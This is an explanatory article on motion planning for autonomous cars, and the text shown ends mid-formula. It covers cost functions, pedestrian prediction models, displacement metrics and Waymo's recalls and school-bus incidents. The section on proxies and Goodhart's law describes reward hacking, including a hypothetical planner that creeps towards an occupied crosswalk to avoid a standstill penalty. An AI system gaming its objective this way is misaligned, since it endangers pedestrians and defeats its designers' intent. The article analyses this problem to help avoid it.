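# Human-aware motion planning for autonomous cars and the safety of their driving objectives

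## What a self-driving car's planner does and what it is told to optimise

Motion planning means deciding where a vehicle should go, and how fast, over the next few seconds. In an autonomous car, a program called the planner does this. It outputs a trajectory, which is a path together with the time at which the car reaches each point on it. Many trajectories are possible at any moment, so the planner needs a way to rank them. Engineers supply one by writing a formula or training a neural network, and it has to stand in for what people want from the car's driving: safety for everyone on or beside the road, a comfortable ride and behaviour that others can anticipate. Human-aware motion planning is the part of the field that treats people on or beside the road as more than obstacles.

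Cars with such planners now carry paying passengers in ordinary traffic. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had opened its service to the public in 14 US cities by September 2026, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). In California alone it completed 1.53 million driverless rides that month, about 357,000 a week, according to Hubbard's analysis of the regulator's data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). A recall that spring covered Waymo's whole driverless fleet of 3,791 vehicles, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Tesla's driverless service runs only in Texas and Florida, but its registered autonomous vehicles in Texas rose from 42 in May to more than 1,500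 in November, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). Chinese companies operate in China and Dubai, still within designated areas, according to Global Times' *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development* (2026). Dnews' *Ο παγκόσμιος στόλος Robotaxi έφτασε περίπου τα 8.000 οχήματα* gives an International Energy Agency figure of about 8,000 robotaxis in 20 cities worldwide, which may already be too low because fleets are growing so fast.

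### From the sensors to the steering

A self-driving car is approaching a crosswalk at 40 km/h while a pedestrian waits at the kerb. The sensing software turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser) into a list of objects, which here contains one person with a position and a speed of zero. Prediction software forecasts whether the person will stay put or step out. The planner then picks a trajectory, and a controller converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands. The cycle repeats on fresh data a fraction of a second later.

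*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) presents a planner small enough to follow step by step. The planner, PDM-Closed, was run in nuPlan, a simulator that draws its scenes from 1,300 hours of real driving and gives the planner the exact position of everything nearby. PDM-Closed first finds the lanes that lead along the route and takes their centreline. It then forecasts the movement of every road user for eight seconds by assuming that each keeps its present speed and direction. It therefore predicts that our pedestrian, who is standing still, will stay still for all eight seconds.

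Next come the candidates. PDM-Closed generates 15 of them, from five target speeds (20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of the speed limit) and three positions in the lane (on the centreline, or a metre to either side). For each candidate a car-following formula from 2000, the Intelligent Driver Model, sets the acceleration:

dv/dt = a · (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²)

In this equation, v is the car's speed, v₀ the target speed, s the distance to the vehicle ahead and s\* the safety margin. The highest acceleration allowed is a, and the exponent δ controls how acceleration falls as the car nears its target speed. On an empty road the last term is zero and the car accelerates until v reaches v₀. When the gap shrinks to s\*, the last term equals one and a moving car slows down. Dauner and colleagues used several target speeds because any single value made the car too aggressive in some scenes and too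 slow in others.

Other planners generate candidate trajectories differently. The method in *Self-Supervised Simultaneous Multi-Step Prediction of Road Dynamics and Cost Map* (2021) draws paths as straight lines, arcs and clothoids (curves that tighten steadily), then pairs them with accelerations between −5 and 5 m/s² and speeds from zero to the limit.

PDM-Closed simulates four seconds of each candidate, including the small errors that the controller will make in following it. It scores the results for progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules, and picks the best. If even the best candidate leads to a forecast collision within two seconds, PDM-Closed issues an emergency brake command instead. This takes 91 milliseconds, so it can make about ten plans a second. The controller uses only the first two seconds of any plan, and a new plan normally arrives long before those run out.

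Frequent replanning lets the planner correct many errors. If the pedestrian steps off the kerb, the car measures the pedestrian's speed as above zero in the next cycle and updates its forecast. But a car at 40 km/h that brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 12 metres to stop, plus the distance it travels before it detects the movement. If the pedestrian steps out closer than that, a new plan can't stop the car in time unless earlier plans had already slowed it.

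### The cost function

The scoring step holds the objective. In its general form, which *Optimizing Passenger Comfort in Cost Functions for Trajectory Planning* (2018) sets out, the cost of a trajectory has two parts: a terminal cost that depends only on where and how the trajectory starts and ends, and a running cost that accumulates along the way. Being two metres short of the destination belongs to the terminal part, a lurch halfway there to the running part. In practice, engineers often write the whole as a weighted sum:

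J = Σ wᵢ fᵢ

Each feature fᵢ measures one thing about the trajectory, such as seconds lost or how hard the car brakes. Each weight wᵢ sets how much a unit of that feature counts, and the planner chooses the trajectory with the lowest cost J. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error, maximise rewards instead. A reward is a cost with its sign reversed, so a cost of 5 is a reward of −5. For this reason, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) treats designing rewards and designing costs as the same problem.

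Invented numbers show how the sum works at the crosswalk. Suppose that a second lost costs 1, that each m/s² of braking costs 1, and that only the weight on each percentage point of collision risk is open. (The risks are absurdly high for a real car, to keep the arithmetic easy.)

| Trajectory | Seconds lost | Braking (m/s²) | Collision risk (%) | J at risk weight 0.5 | J at risk weight 2 | J at risk weight 10 |
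|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0 | 0 | 5 | **2.5** | 10 | 50 |
| Ease off | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | **5** | 13 |
| Stop at the line | 7 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 | **9** |

The scene and the sensor data are the same in all three columns, and a single weight determines whether the car drives past, slows or stops. The right weight can't be derived mathematically, so designers have to choose it and then audit its effects. Some scoring schemes also use more than a plain sum. In nuPlan's driving score, penalties multiply the weighted average, so hitting another vehicle reduces the total to zero however smooth the ride was.

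### What "human-aware" adds

A planner that only avoids collisions could use distance as its only feature, but it might then stop ten centimetres from a pedestrian without penalty. Human-aware planning adds features for how the driving feels to passengers and people outside the car, and for how easily others can predict what the car will do. For example, a pedestrian at a crosswalk can tell that a car will stop if it slows early and steadily, but not if it brakes at the last moment, even though the two may score equally on collision avoidance.

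Pedestrians also respond to the car, and are more likely to cross if it slows. PDM-Closed ignores this and tests all 15 candidate trajectories against a single forecast. The collision risk in each row of the table should instead come from a separate forecast of what the pedestrian would do if the car followed that trajectory. Several of the planners that Dauner and colleagues review do this, but it makes prediction much harder.

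Each addition also brings in another party with its own interests. Knox and colleagues list passengers, nearby pedestrians and cyclists, residents, regulators, manufacturers and taxi companies among those with a stake in the objective, and note that the proper balance may differ by region. They found no research on measuring how well a formula serves such a group. That gap seems to me the more serious difficulty, because better sensors would not close it.

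### Where the objective sits in a learned planner

The design described so far is modular. Separate programs sense, predict, plan and control, and an engineer can read the planner's cost function. An end-to-end system instead uses one neural network, trained to turn sensor data into a trajectory. It may have no cost function to read while the car is driving. Its objective is in the training loss, the number that training reduces by adjusting the network's parameters.

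Dauner and colleagues built a simple learned planner as well, PDM-Open, which shows the consequence, although it starts from map data and not from raw sensor data. Its inputs are the lane centreline and the car's own last two seconds of motion, with no other road users at all. They trained it on about 177,000 scenarios to reproduce the path of the human driver, using what mathematicians call an L1 loss, which adds up the absolute differences between predicted and recorded positions:

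L = Σₜ |ŵₜ − wₜ|

This sum counts a half-metre error the same on an empty road as beside a pedestrian. PDM-Open's network learned what its loss rewarded, scoring 86 out of 100 for resemblance to the human recordings, the best of all the planners tested. But the loss was a poor guide to driving. In simulation, PDM-Open's small errors accumulated, in one scene until the car left the road, and its driving scores were 50 and 54. PDM-Closed scored only 42 for resemblance but 92 to 93 for driving.

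Commercial systems mix the two designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes two networks that encode the scene. One combines the sensor data, and the other is a vision-language model for unusual situations such as a burning vehicle ahead. Both feed a decoder that predicts other road users, generates trajectories for the car and supplies signals for validating them. Tsui's slides *ML at Waymo* (2026) also show driving actions and predictions coming from the same decoder. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks because even the best models still hallucinate. He was speaking about competitors, which is a reason to give his argument somewhat less weight. Anyone auditing a car with a mixed design would need to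 examine both its training and whatever test the validation step applies, because each contains part of the objective.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The intended objective is what designers, passengers and other road users want from the car's driving, and what the law requires of it. Nobody can write it down in full, so engineers optimise a proxy, which is a measurable quantity such as seconds lost, braking in m/s² or distance from a human driver's path. Misspecification is a mismatch between the proxy and the intended objective that makes worse driving score better. It can lead to reward hacking, in which the system scores well on the proxy by doing something its designers did not want. For example, a cost function may be misspecified because it penalises every second at a standstill, and a planner may then hack the reward by creeping towards an occupied crosswalk at walking pace.

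Knox and colleagues examined 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 rewarded rules of thumb about how to drive well, rather than the outcomes that good driving should produce. One paper penalised lane changes. Staying in lane often goes with calm, safe driving in ordinary traffic, but the penalty also discourages a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. Another rewarded staying near the centre of the track, and its developers conceded that this made their cars take worse lines. These are examples of Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. A proxy can match good driving closely across everything that human drivers normally do, but stop matching it once an optimiser searches for the trajectories with the highest score. Better optimisation does not fix this mismatch and can make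 it worse.

### Three causes of bad driving

A car can drive badly because its objective is wrong, because faulty sensing or prediction gives the planner a wrong picture of the world, or because the planner's search misses the best trajectory. The crosswalk table illustrates all three. With a risk weight of 0.5, the car drives past the pedestrian because the objective gives too little weight to the danger. If the forecast wrongly has the pedestrian standing still, the risk is zero in every row, and "keep speed" has the lowest cost at any risk weight. If the list of candidates lacks "stop at the line", a planner with a risk weight of 10 chooses to ease off at a cost of 13, even though stopping would have a cost of 9.

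The three causes need different repairs. Raising the weight on safety does nothing about a risk that the forecast puts at zero. Dauner and colleagues measured two of the causes separately by removing parts of PDM-Closed. In simulation with reactive traffic, the complete planner scored 92. It scored 86 without the forecast of other road users, 88 without the range of target speeds, and 89 without the sideways offsets. The experiment could not expose a wrong objective, because the planner's scoring formula closely resembled the benchmark's.

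Failures on the road can have more than one cause. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. The incident led the regulator to open an investigation, described in NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo later explained this type of failure in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software included features to keep the car from impeding priority vehicles such as buses. After a release on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the intentions of others, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes compute that it was in the way and move off while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

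This behaviour required two faults. The new predictions led to doubtful judgements that the car was obstructing someone, and the order of priorities allowed clearing the way to take precedence over staying put. The features had been in the software before without causing this behaviour, so the earlier predictions had in effect hidden the bad ranking. Waymo changed the ranking as a remedy. The filing, which covered 3,067 vehicles, lists 12 citations and no collisions.

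Much the same behaviour can also result from false information. On 12 January 2026, after the fix, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent its remote assistance staff a prompt asking whether the bus had active signals. An agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, gives this preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), and had not yet determined a probable cause. On these facts, reordering the car's priorities would not have helped, because a human had given it false information. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, since most of the violations under review came after the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles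 over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

The public record does not always show whether a failure came from the software's picture of the world or from its objective. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car met a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to the recall filing that NHTSA published, the software detected water that might be impassable, and the car slowed down but still drove in. The software may have underestimated the depth, or the objective may have penalised driving into doubtful water too lightly compared with stopping on a fast road. The filing's field for the cause is blank. Waymo's interim remedy, which did not depend on the cause, was to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding.

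## Predicting where pedestrians and drivers will go

A planner can only avoid dangers that appear in its forecast. Engineers can produce this forecast with any of four main families of prediction model. The simplest uses only a person's current velocity, while the most elaborate uses a map and everyone's recent movements. Some models predict a single future, and others predict several, with a probability for each.

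### Constant velocity and social forces

PDM-Closed's forecast is a constant-velocity model. For a person at position p₀ with velocity v, it gives:

p(t) = p₀ + v·t

A forecast that assumes people will keep moving as they are needs no map or training, and it works well for a car cruising on a motorway. It fails when people change what they are doing. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested this method in 50 recorded scenes where another road user's path crossed or joined the car's. Its six-second forecasts were off by 8.2 metres on average. In a version that makes six guesses by varying how the person turns or accelerates, the best guess came within 4.0 metres.

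The social force model adds the person's surroundings. Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, described walkers as if forces were pushing them around. The forces stand for motives, and their sum gives the change in the velocity that the person would like to have. The inputs are a destination, the positions and velocities of people nearby, and the position of walls and other borders. The output is a path, which can include random fluctuations. The first force drives the person towards the destination:

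F = (v₀·e − v) / τ

Here v₀ is the desired speed, e the direction to the destination, v the current velocity and τ the time the person takes to adjust. Helbing and Molnár used an average desired speed of 1.34 m/s and a τ of 0.5 seconds, so a person starting from rest accelerates at 2.7 m/s².

Repulsion keeps people apart. Each other person creates a potential V, like a hill in the landscape, and the force is its downhill slope:

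f = −∇V(b), with V(b) = V₀·exp(−b/σ)

For someone standing still, b is the distance to that person. For someone walking, the hill is an ellipse stretched along the direction of travel, because a walker needs room for the next step. With the published values (V₀ = 2.1 m²/s², σ = 0.3 m), a stationary person repels a walker with an acceleration of 1.3 m/s² at half a metre and 0.25 m/s² at a metre. Walls and street edges also repel walkers, with a potential of U₀·exp(−r/R), where r is the distance to the border, U₀ is 10 m²/s² and R is 0.2 m.

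Attraction works the other way round:

f = −∇W(r, t)

The potential W rises with distance r from a friend or a shop window, so its slope pulls the person towards them. The pull fades over time t as interest declines. Helbing and Molnár gave W no specific formula and left attraction out of their simulations. They halved the influence of anything outside a pedestrian's 200-degree field of view.

Their simulated walkers formed lanes and took turns at a narrow door, as real crowds do. This is weaker evidence that the model would work for a car, which has to forecast what one person will do at one kerb. The forecast also depends heavily on which borders an engineer enters. If the kerb is entered as a border, its repulsion cancels the 2.7 m/s² pull of a destination across the street at a distance of about 0.6 metres, so a simulated pedestrian of average speed stops there and never crosses. If the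 engineer then removes the border only at marked crosswalks, the model will forecast that people cross only there.

### Goals and the exponential choice model

Goal-directed models assume that a person is trying to get somewhere and usually takes steps that help. The inputs are a list of possible goals, a formula for the value of each step and the steps observed so far. The outputs are a probability for each goal and a spread of future positions. The chance that the person takes step u is proportional to exp(β·Q(u)):

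P(u) = exp(β·Q(u)) / Σ exp(β·Q(u′))

Q(u) is the value of starting with step u, and the sum runs over all the steps the person could take. The parameter β sets how strongly the person favours higher-value steps. At β = 0 every step is equally likely, and at a very high β the person almost always takes the best one.

In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) gave each step a value of minus its length, minus the distance then left to the goal. For example, a woman on the pavement, 2 metres from the kerb, could be heading for a shop 10 metres straight ahead, across the street, or for a bus stop 10 metres along the pavement. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that she moves one metre each second, either towards the road or along the pavement towards the bus stop. β is 1, and the car starts with a 20 per cent probability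 that she will cross.

She steps towards the road. If the shop is her goal, 9 metres remain and the step has a value of −10. The step along the pavement would have left 10.05 metres, for a value of −11.05. The chance of the step she took is therefore e^−10 / (e^−10 + e^−11.05), or 74 per cent. If the bus stop is her goal, it is 26 per cent. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each goal by the chance of the observed step, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

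0.2 × 0.74 / (0.2 × 0.74 + 0.8 × 0.26) = 0.42

| Observation | Chance of this step if she is crossing | Chance if she is going to the bus stop | Probability that she will cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 20% |
| First metre towards the road | 74% | 26% | 42% |
| Second metre towards the road | 74% | 24% | 69% |

She is now at the kerb, two seconds later. A car at 40 km/h travels 22 metres in that time. With a β of 0.05, the same two steps would have raised the probability to only 22 per cent. With a β of 10, the first step alone would have raised it above 99.9 per cent. This value formula also penalises distance but not time, so there is no penalty for standing still. If she waits at the kerb for a gap in traffic, the car's estimate of her goal barely changes.

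### Inferring β while driving

The right β varies between people and over time, so Fisac and colleagues had the robot estimate it continuously. They treat β as a measure of how well the model explains a person's behavior, not of how rational the person is, since someone who strays from the forecast may have a good reason that the robot can't detect.

Suppose there is no crosswalk here and the bus stop is the only goal on the car's list. The car considers two values of β equally likely: 1, which means she is walking to the bus stop more or less directly, and 0, which means her steps are unrelated to the bus stop. Her first step towards the road has a 26 per cent chance under β = 1 and a 50 per cent chance under β = 0. The probability of β = 1 therefore drops from 50 to 34 per cent after that step, and to 20 per cent after the second.

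The forecast widens as a result. The car that updates β gives a 45 per cent chance that her next step takes her into the road, compared with 23 per cent for a car that kept β at 1 and about one in 200,000 for a car that had fixed β at 10. The updating car still has not identified the shop as her destination, but it has detected that its explanation does not fit her movements, which is enough to justify slowing down.

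Fisac and colleagues used about ten values of β and gradually reduced the influence of older observations. They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter that had to fly past. They compared the updating method with β fixed at 0.05 (low confidence) and at 10 (high confidence). When people walked straight to a known goal, all three methods kept similar distances. When people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's model, the updating robot almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner, while both fixed versions came closer to the person. With an unknown goal, the distances were again similar, but the updating robot was several seconds faster. Permanently low confidence was therefore not safer here, although it produces the widest forecasts.

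A car is a harder case than this quadcopter, which flew at no more than 0.25 m/s. The planner rejected any point on a trajectory with a collision probability above 1 per cent, and it approximated the risk of the whole trajectory by the risk at its worst moment. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation is optimistic and rely on replanning to correct it. At 40 km/h a car moves 44 times as fast and has far less time to replan. The method also can't react until a person's movement departs from the model's predictions, so it would have no warning if a child walked normally along the pavement until the moment of running into the road.

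### Learned networks

Learned predictors use patterns from recorded traffic instead of the hand-written value formula. Bouzidi and colleagues tested three predictors, MTR, Wayformer and Autobot. Each receives one second of data on the positions, velocities, headings and sizes of the nearest road users and the person whose path it is predicting. It also receives a map of everything within 100 metres, including lane centrelines, crosswalks and traffic lights. It returns six possible trajectories for the next six seconds, each with a probability and a margin of uncertainty around every point. For the woman at the kerb, one trajectory might cross the street and another might continue to the bus stop.

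The networks range from 1.5 million parameters for Autobot to 65 million for MTR. In the 50 difficult scenes, Wayformer's best trajectory ended 1.95 metres from the true position, half the error of the six simple guesses. But unlike a list of goals and a value of β, the networks' parameters don't show an engineer the reason for a forecast.

### Displacement error

Researchers usually rank predictors by average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the forecast and the recorded positions over all T time steps:

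ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖

Final displacement error (FDE) uses only the last step. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) calls such distances the most widely adopted metrics. They take little computation and need only a recording.

As a proxy for safe planning, ADE has the same flaw as PDM-Open's training loss. It measures the size of an error but not its consequences. A forecast that places a pedestrian a metre too far along the pavement gets the same score as one that places her at the kerb when she is a metre into the lane, although the car still passes her safely in the first case and may kill her in the second.

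Averaging also hides rare errors. If a predictor is exactly right about 99 people and 2 metres wrong about the hundredth, its average error is 2 centimetres. According to Bouzidi and colleagues, only 8 centimetres separate the top 20 entries on the leaderboard for Waymo's public dataset. Nobody can tell from a difference of that size which entry would make the safest car.

Predictors that output several forecasts are usually scored only on their most accurate one, in a variant called minADE. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) argues that this rewards lucky guesses, because it's impossible to tell on the road which forecast will come true, and averages over 20 predictions instead. A network could rank the woman's crossing sixth, with a probability of 2 per cent, and still get a perfect minADE, even though a planner that acts only on the most likely future would ignore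 that forecast.

Scoring people one at a time also means that minADE can score a combination of movements that appears in no forecast. For example, if a driver yields and a pedestrian crosses in one forecast, and the driver continues and the pedestrian waits in another, minADE may take the driver from one and the pedestrian from the other. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a joint version, minSADE, which uses a single forecast for the whole scene.

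PDM-Open's results showed that closeness to a human driver's path is a poor guide to how well a planner drives, and newer studies of planned paths agree. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had annotators judge whether a planner's departure from the expert path added a danger in 151 unusual scenes. Of the three planners tested, Poutine had the smallest displacement (2.44 metres) but added a danger in 65 per cent of scenes. RAP had the largest displacement (2.62 metres) and the lowest rate, 51 per cent. The annotators judged pictures of planned paths, so these rates don't measure collisions. Larger displacements did tend to be more dangerous within one planner's output, so the measure has some use, but it failed at ranking planners against each other, which is what leaderboards use it for.

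Simulated driving gives a similar result. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), plans from episodes that ended in a collision lay a median of 1.2 metres from the human path, compared with 2.0 metres for plans from completed episodes.

### Does better prediction produce better driving?

Researchers can compare how predictors affect driving by connecting each one to the same planner and letting it drive. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested eight predictors with two planners in a simulator whose traffic reacts to the car. The study combined safety, speed and smoothness into one driving score. A predictor's average displacement error (ADE) on recorded data had no significant correlation with that score.

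Measuring ADE during the simulated drives, rather than on fixed recordings, removed much of the mismatch. A forecast changes how the car drives, which changes what the people around it do next, and a recording can't capture that. This effect accounted for 77 per cent of the mismatch with one planner and 70 per cent with the other.

Computing time also affected the driving score. With the more sophisticated planner running in real time, constant velocity gave the best score, 0.753, against 0.616 for a neural network called HiVT. HiVT's forecasts took 24 milliseconds, while constant velocity's took one. When Tran and colleagues slowed the simulation thirtyfold, so that the planner had time to spare, constant velocity scored 0.761 and HiVT 0.753, which suggests that most of HiVT's deficit came from the delay.

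Bouzidi and colleagues used newer predictors and two other planners. One plans only around the most likely future of each road user. The other prepares contingency plans for several possible futures. These plans all start the same way, so the car can wait before committing to one. The researchers could include a perfect forecast for comparison because the other road users replayed their recorded movements.

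| Predictor | Error of best forecast (m) | Driving score, single-future planner | Collisions | Driving score, contingency planner | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast | 0 | 0.746 | 12% | 0.881 | 2% |
| Wayformer | 0.87 | 0.654 | 14% | 0.837 | 6% |
| MTR | 0.94 | 0.697 | 12% | 0.818 | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 | 0.697 | 16% | 0.850 | 2% |
| Simple kinematic models | 2.93 (one guess), 1.52 (six) | 0.697 | 18% | 0.748 | 4% |

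With perfect forecasts, the single-future planner still collided in 12 per cent of scenes. Better prediction could not have prevented those collisions, so the cause lies in the planner or its objective. Replacing it with the contingency planner raised the score with every predictor. The contingency planner did better with learned forecasts than with simple ones, but the learned predictor with the smallest error did not lead to the best driving. MTR-Mini led to better driving than the full MTR, despite having 86 per cent fewer parameters. The collision rates are imprecise, because one collision in 50 scenes is 2 per cent.

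The two experiments had different results on whether steady forecasts matter. Autobot's forecasts jumped between futures from one moment to the next, and Bouzidi and colleagues think this is why the single-future planner drove poorly with them. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between how steady the forecasts were and how well the car drove. The experiments used different planners, so both results could be right.

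In a larger comparison, *Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) ran one planner through 9,059 scenes with three learned predictors. Lower ADE went with worse overall driving, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.40. The link was mostly with efficiency and comfort, and the correlation with collisions was close to zero. Differences between scenes could produce part of the overall correlation, because in a traffic jam nobody moves far, so forecasts are accurate and the car makes little progress.

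Da and colleagues propose rewarding predictors for accuracy in simple scenes and for a wide spread of forecasts in critical ones, such as busy junctions. Their combined score correlated with good driving for all three predictors, but only at 0.18 to 0.27. Spread alone was not a reliable indicator of good driving, with a correlation of +0.61 for Autobot and about −0.59 for the other two. A planner needs forecasts of the plausible ways someone might move, but a predictor can also increase spread by adding implausible ones.

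### Where forecasts fail systematically

Forecasts are less accurate in interactive scenes, where the car most needs them. The learned predictors that Bouzidi and colleagues tested had errors about 50 per cent higher in the 50 interactive scenes than across the wider nuPlan data. Wayformer's error, for example, rose from 0.57 to 0.87 metres. *Beyond ADE and FDE* (2025) also reports that the usual averages hide failures in particular kinds of scene, and measures how a forecast changes depending on how close other road users are.

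A model that assumes people cross only at crosswalks puts those who cross elsewhere at risk. Its list of goals may include no destination across the street, or it may have a border that simulated pedestrians cannot cross. The software in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 did not account for crossings outside crosswalks. A learned network can pick up the same assumption from its data, since crosswalks are among its inputs and most recorded crossings may happen there. Inferring β helps when a person's goal is missing from the list, but only after the person has begun to move towards the road.

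Tran, Bouzidi, Da and their colleagues do not give separate error figures for children or wheelchair users in their main results. In nuPlan, the planner receives road users as vehicles, pedestrians or bicycles, so it can distinguish a child or a wheelchair user only by size and movement. The social force simulations drew desired speeds from a normal distribution with a mean of 1.34 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.26 m/s, so they would rarely include anyone who prefers 0.7 m/s. Large errors for a small group barely change the average. If one pedestrian in a hundred used a wheelchair and the forecast errors for them were three times as large, a typical error of 60 centimetres would rise by 1.2 centimetres. Developers would have to report errors for each group to find such a gap.

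Occlusion occurs when a parked van or another object hides someone from the car's sensors. Tran and colleagues tested whether prediction error tracked driving quality more closely when they included road users whom the car had seen only intermittently. The correlation improved by 0.16 with one planner and worsened by 0.22 with the other, so the result is inconclusive, and the experiment did not measure the error for hidden pedestrians. All the models described here start from a person whom the sensors have already detected. They have no position or velocity to extrapolate for someone who is still behind the van, and ADE doesn't count the missing forecast. To slow down for that person, the planner needs a rule or penalty that discourages driving fast past places where someone could be hidden.

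## Planning when people react to the car

PDM-Closed forecasts what everyone will do and then plans around the forecast, so it treats people as moving obstacles. It can usually find a way past them in light traffic, but in a dense crowd there may be no safe path, and a robot that plans this way stops or makes a long detour where a person would have walked straight through. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, which Trautman and Krause addressed in *Unfreezing the robot* (2010).

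Uncertain forecasts are one cause. If people are standing 3 metres apart and the forecast allows each of them to drift by up to half a metre per second in any direction, then after three seconds each person's possible positions fill a circle 3 metres wide. The circles touch, leaving no gap for the robot to pass through. Inferring β would close the gaps even sooner, because it widens the forecast when someone behaves unexpectedly.

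*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats an argument from earlier work that a robot whose planner doesn't model cooperation could freeze even if it knew every person's path in advance. For example, suppose a car on a slip road needs a 25-metre gap to merge, but the gaps in the traffic beside it are 20 metres. Even a perfect forecast of that traffic would contain no usable gap. Some drivers would slow down if the car edged over, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed can't account for this.

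Some methods avoid the crowd instead. *Frozone*, by Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020), predicts the zone where a robot would get stuck and steers the robot around it. They report over 80 per cent less freezing in challenging scenarios with small indoor robots. A car at the end of a slip road cannot detour around the traffic, so it needs some model of how other drivers will respond to it.

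### The other driver's best response

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) includes the other driver's reaction in the car's optimisation. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) details the method, which starts by modelling driving as a game in which the car and the human each have a reward that depends on what both do. Solving the full game takes too long for a moving car, and Sadigh notes that people tend not to follow its equilibrium in everyday tasks.

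She therefore simplifies it to a leader-follower game. The car commits to a series of actions u_R, and the human picks the response that maximises her own reward R_H, given the current state x (everyone's position, heading and speed):

u_H\*(x, u_R) = argmax over u_H of R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

The car then chooses the actions that maximise its own reward R_R, taking her response into account:

u_R\* = argmax over u_R of R_R(x, u_R, u_H\*(x, u_R))

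The human driver's reward is a weighted sum of features such as speed, lane position and closeness to other cars. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the weights from driving recorded in a simulator.

To improve a plan, the optimiser needs to know how her response changes when the car's actions change slightly. At her best response, a small change in her own actions gains her nothing, so the slope of R_H is zero. Differentiating that condition gives:

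∂u_H\*/∂u_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

In an invented example, a car merging ahead of a driver can take c metres of the gap in front of her. She chooses her braking, b m/s², to maximise R_H = −b² − (c − b)², where b² is the discomfort of braking and (c − b)² is the danger that remains. Her best response is b = c/2, so each extra metre the car takes makes her brake 0.5 m/s² harder. The formula gives the same slope, because the second derivative of R_H with respect to b is −4 and the mixed derivative is 2.

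Suppose the car's reward is 2c − (c − b)², which is progress minus the remaining danger. A planner that treats her as a moving obstacle assumes that b is zero and takes 1 metre. A planner with the same reward function that assumes she will make her best response is far more assertive. It takes 4 metres and predicts that she will brake at 2 m/s².

The car replans after every step, but the method still assumes that the human driver knows the car's plan in advance. Sadigh justifies this by arguing that the planning horizon is short enough for a person to predict what the car will do.

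### How drivers reacted in the simulator

Sadigh tested the planner on ten licensed drivers, who used a steering wheel and pedals in a two-dimensional simulator. In the control runs, the car earned reward only for its own speed and for avoiding collisions. In the other runs, it also earned reward for changing the human's driving in a particular way.

| Change rewarded | What the car did | How the drivers responded | Test result |
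|---|---|---|---|
| Human slows down | Merged in front | Their squared speed was lower | F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| Human moves left or right | Blocked two lanes | They moved towards the free lane | F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001 |
| Human crosses the junction first | Backed up slightly | More of them went first | χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

Differences this clear would very rarely arise by chance, though the test statistics don't show how large they are. The drivers' paths shifted in the intended direction but didn't match the model exactly. The sample was small, and people may react differently in a simulator, where they can't get hurt, than they would on a road. The more important result is that the planner found these manoeuvres by itself, since it is unsurprising that people brake when a car cuts in front of them.

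The best example is the car that reverses at a four-way stop to let a human driver go first. Nobody programmed this signal. The learned reward penalises the human for being close to another car, so when the car backs up, crossing becomes her best response. But the game includes only the car and one human driver, so the planner would not account for a cyclist waiting behind the car. Sadigh names this restriction as one of the method's biggest limitations.

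### Probing a driver's style

One learned reward can't describe everyone, because some drivers never brake for a merging car and others aren't looking. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, combined the original planner with a method for finding out what kind of driver the car has met. The car keeps a probability for each driving style and updates it with Bayes' rule. It also earns reward for actions that make it more certain:

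r = H(b_t) − H(b_t+1) + λ · r_goal

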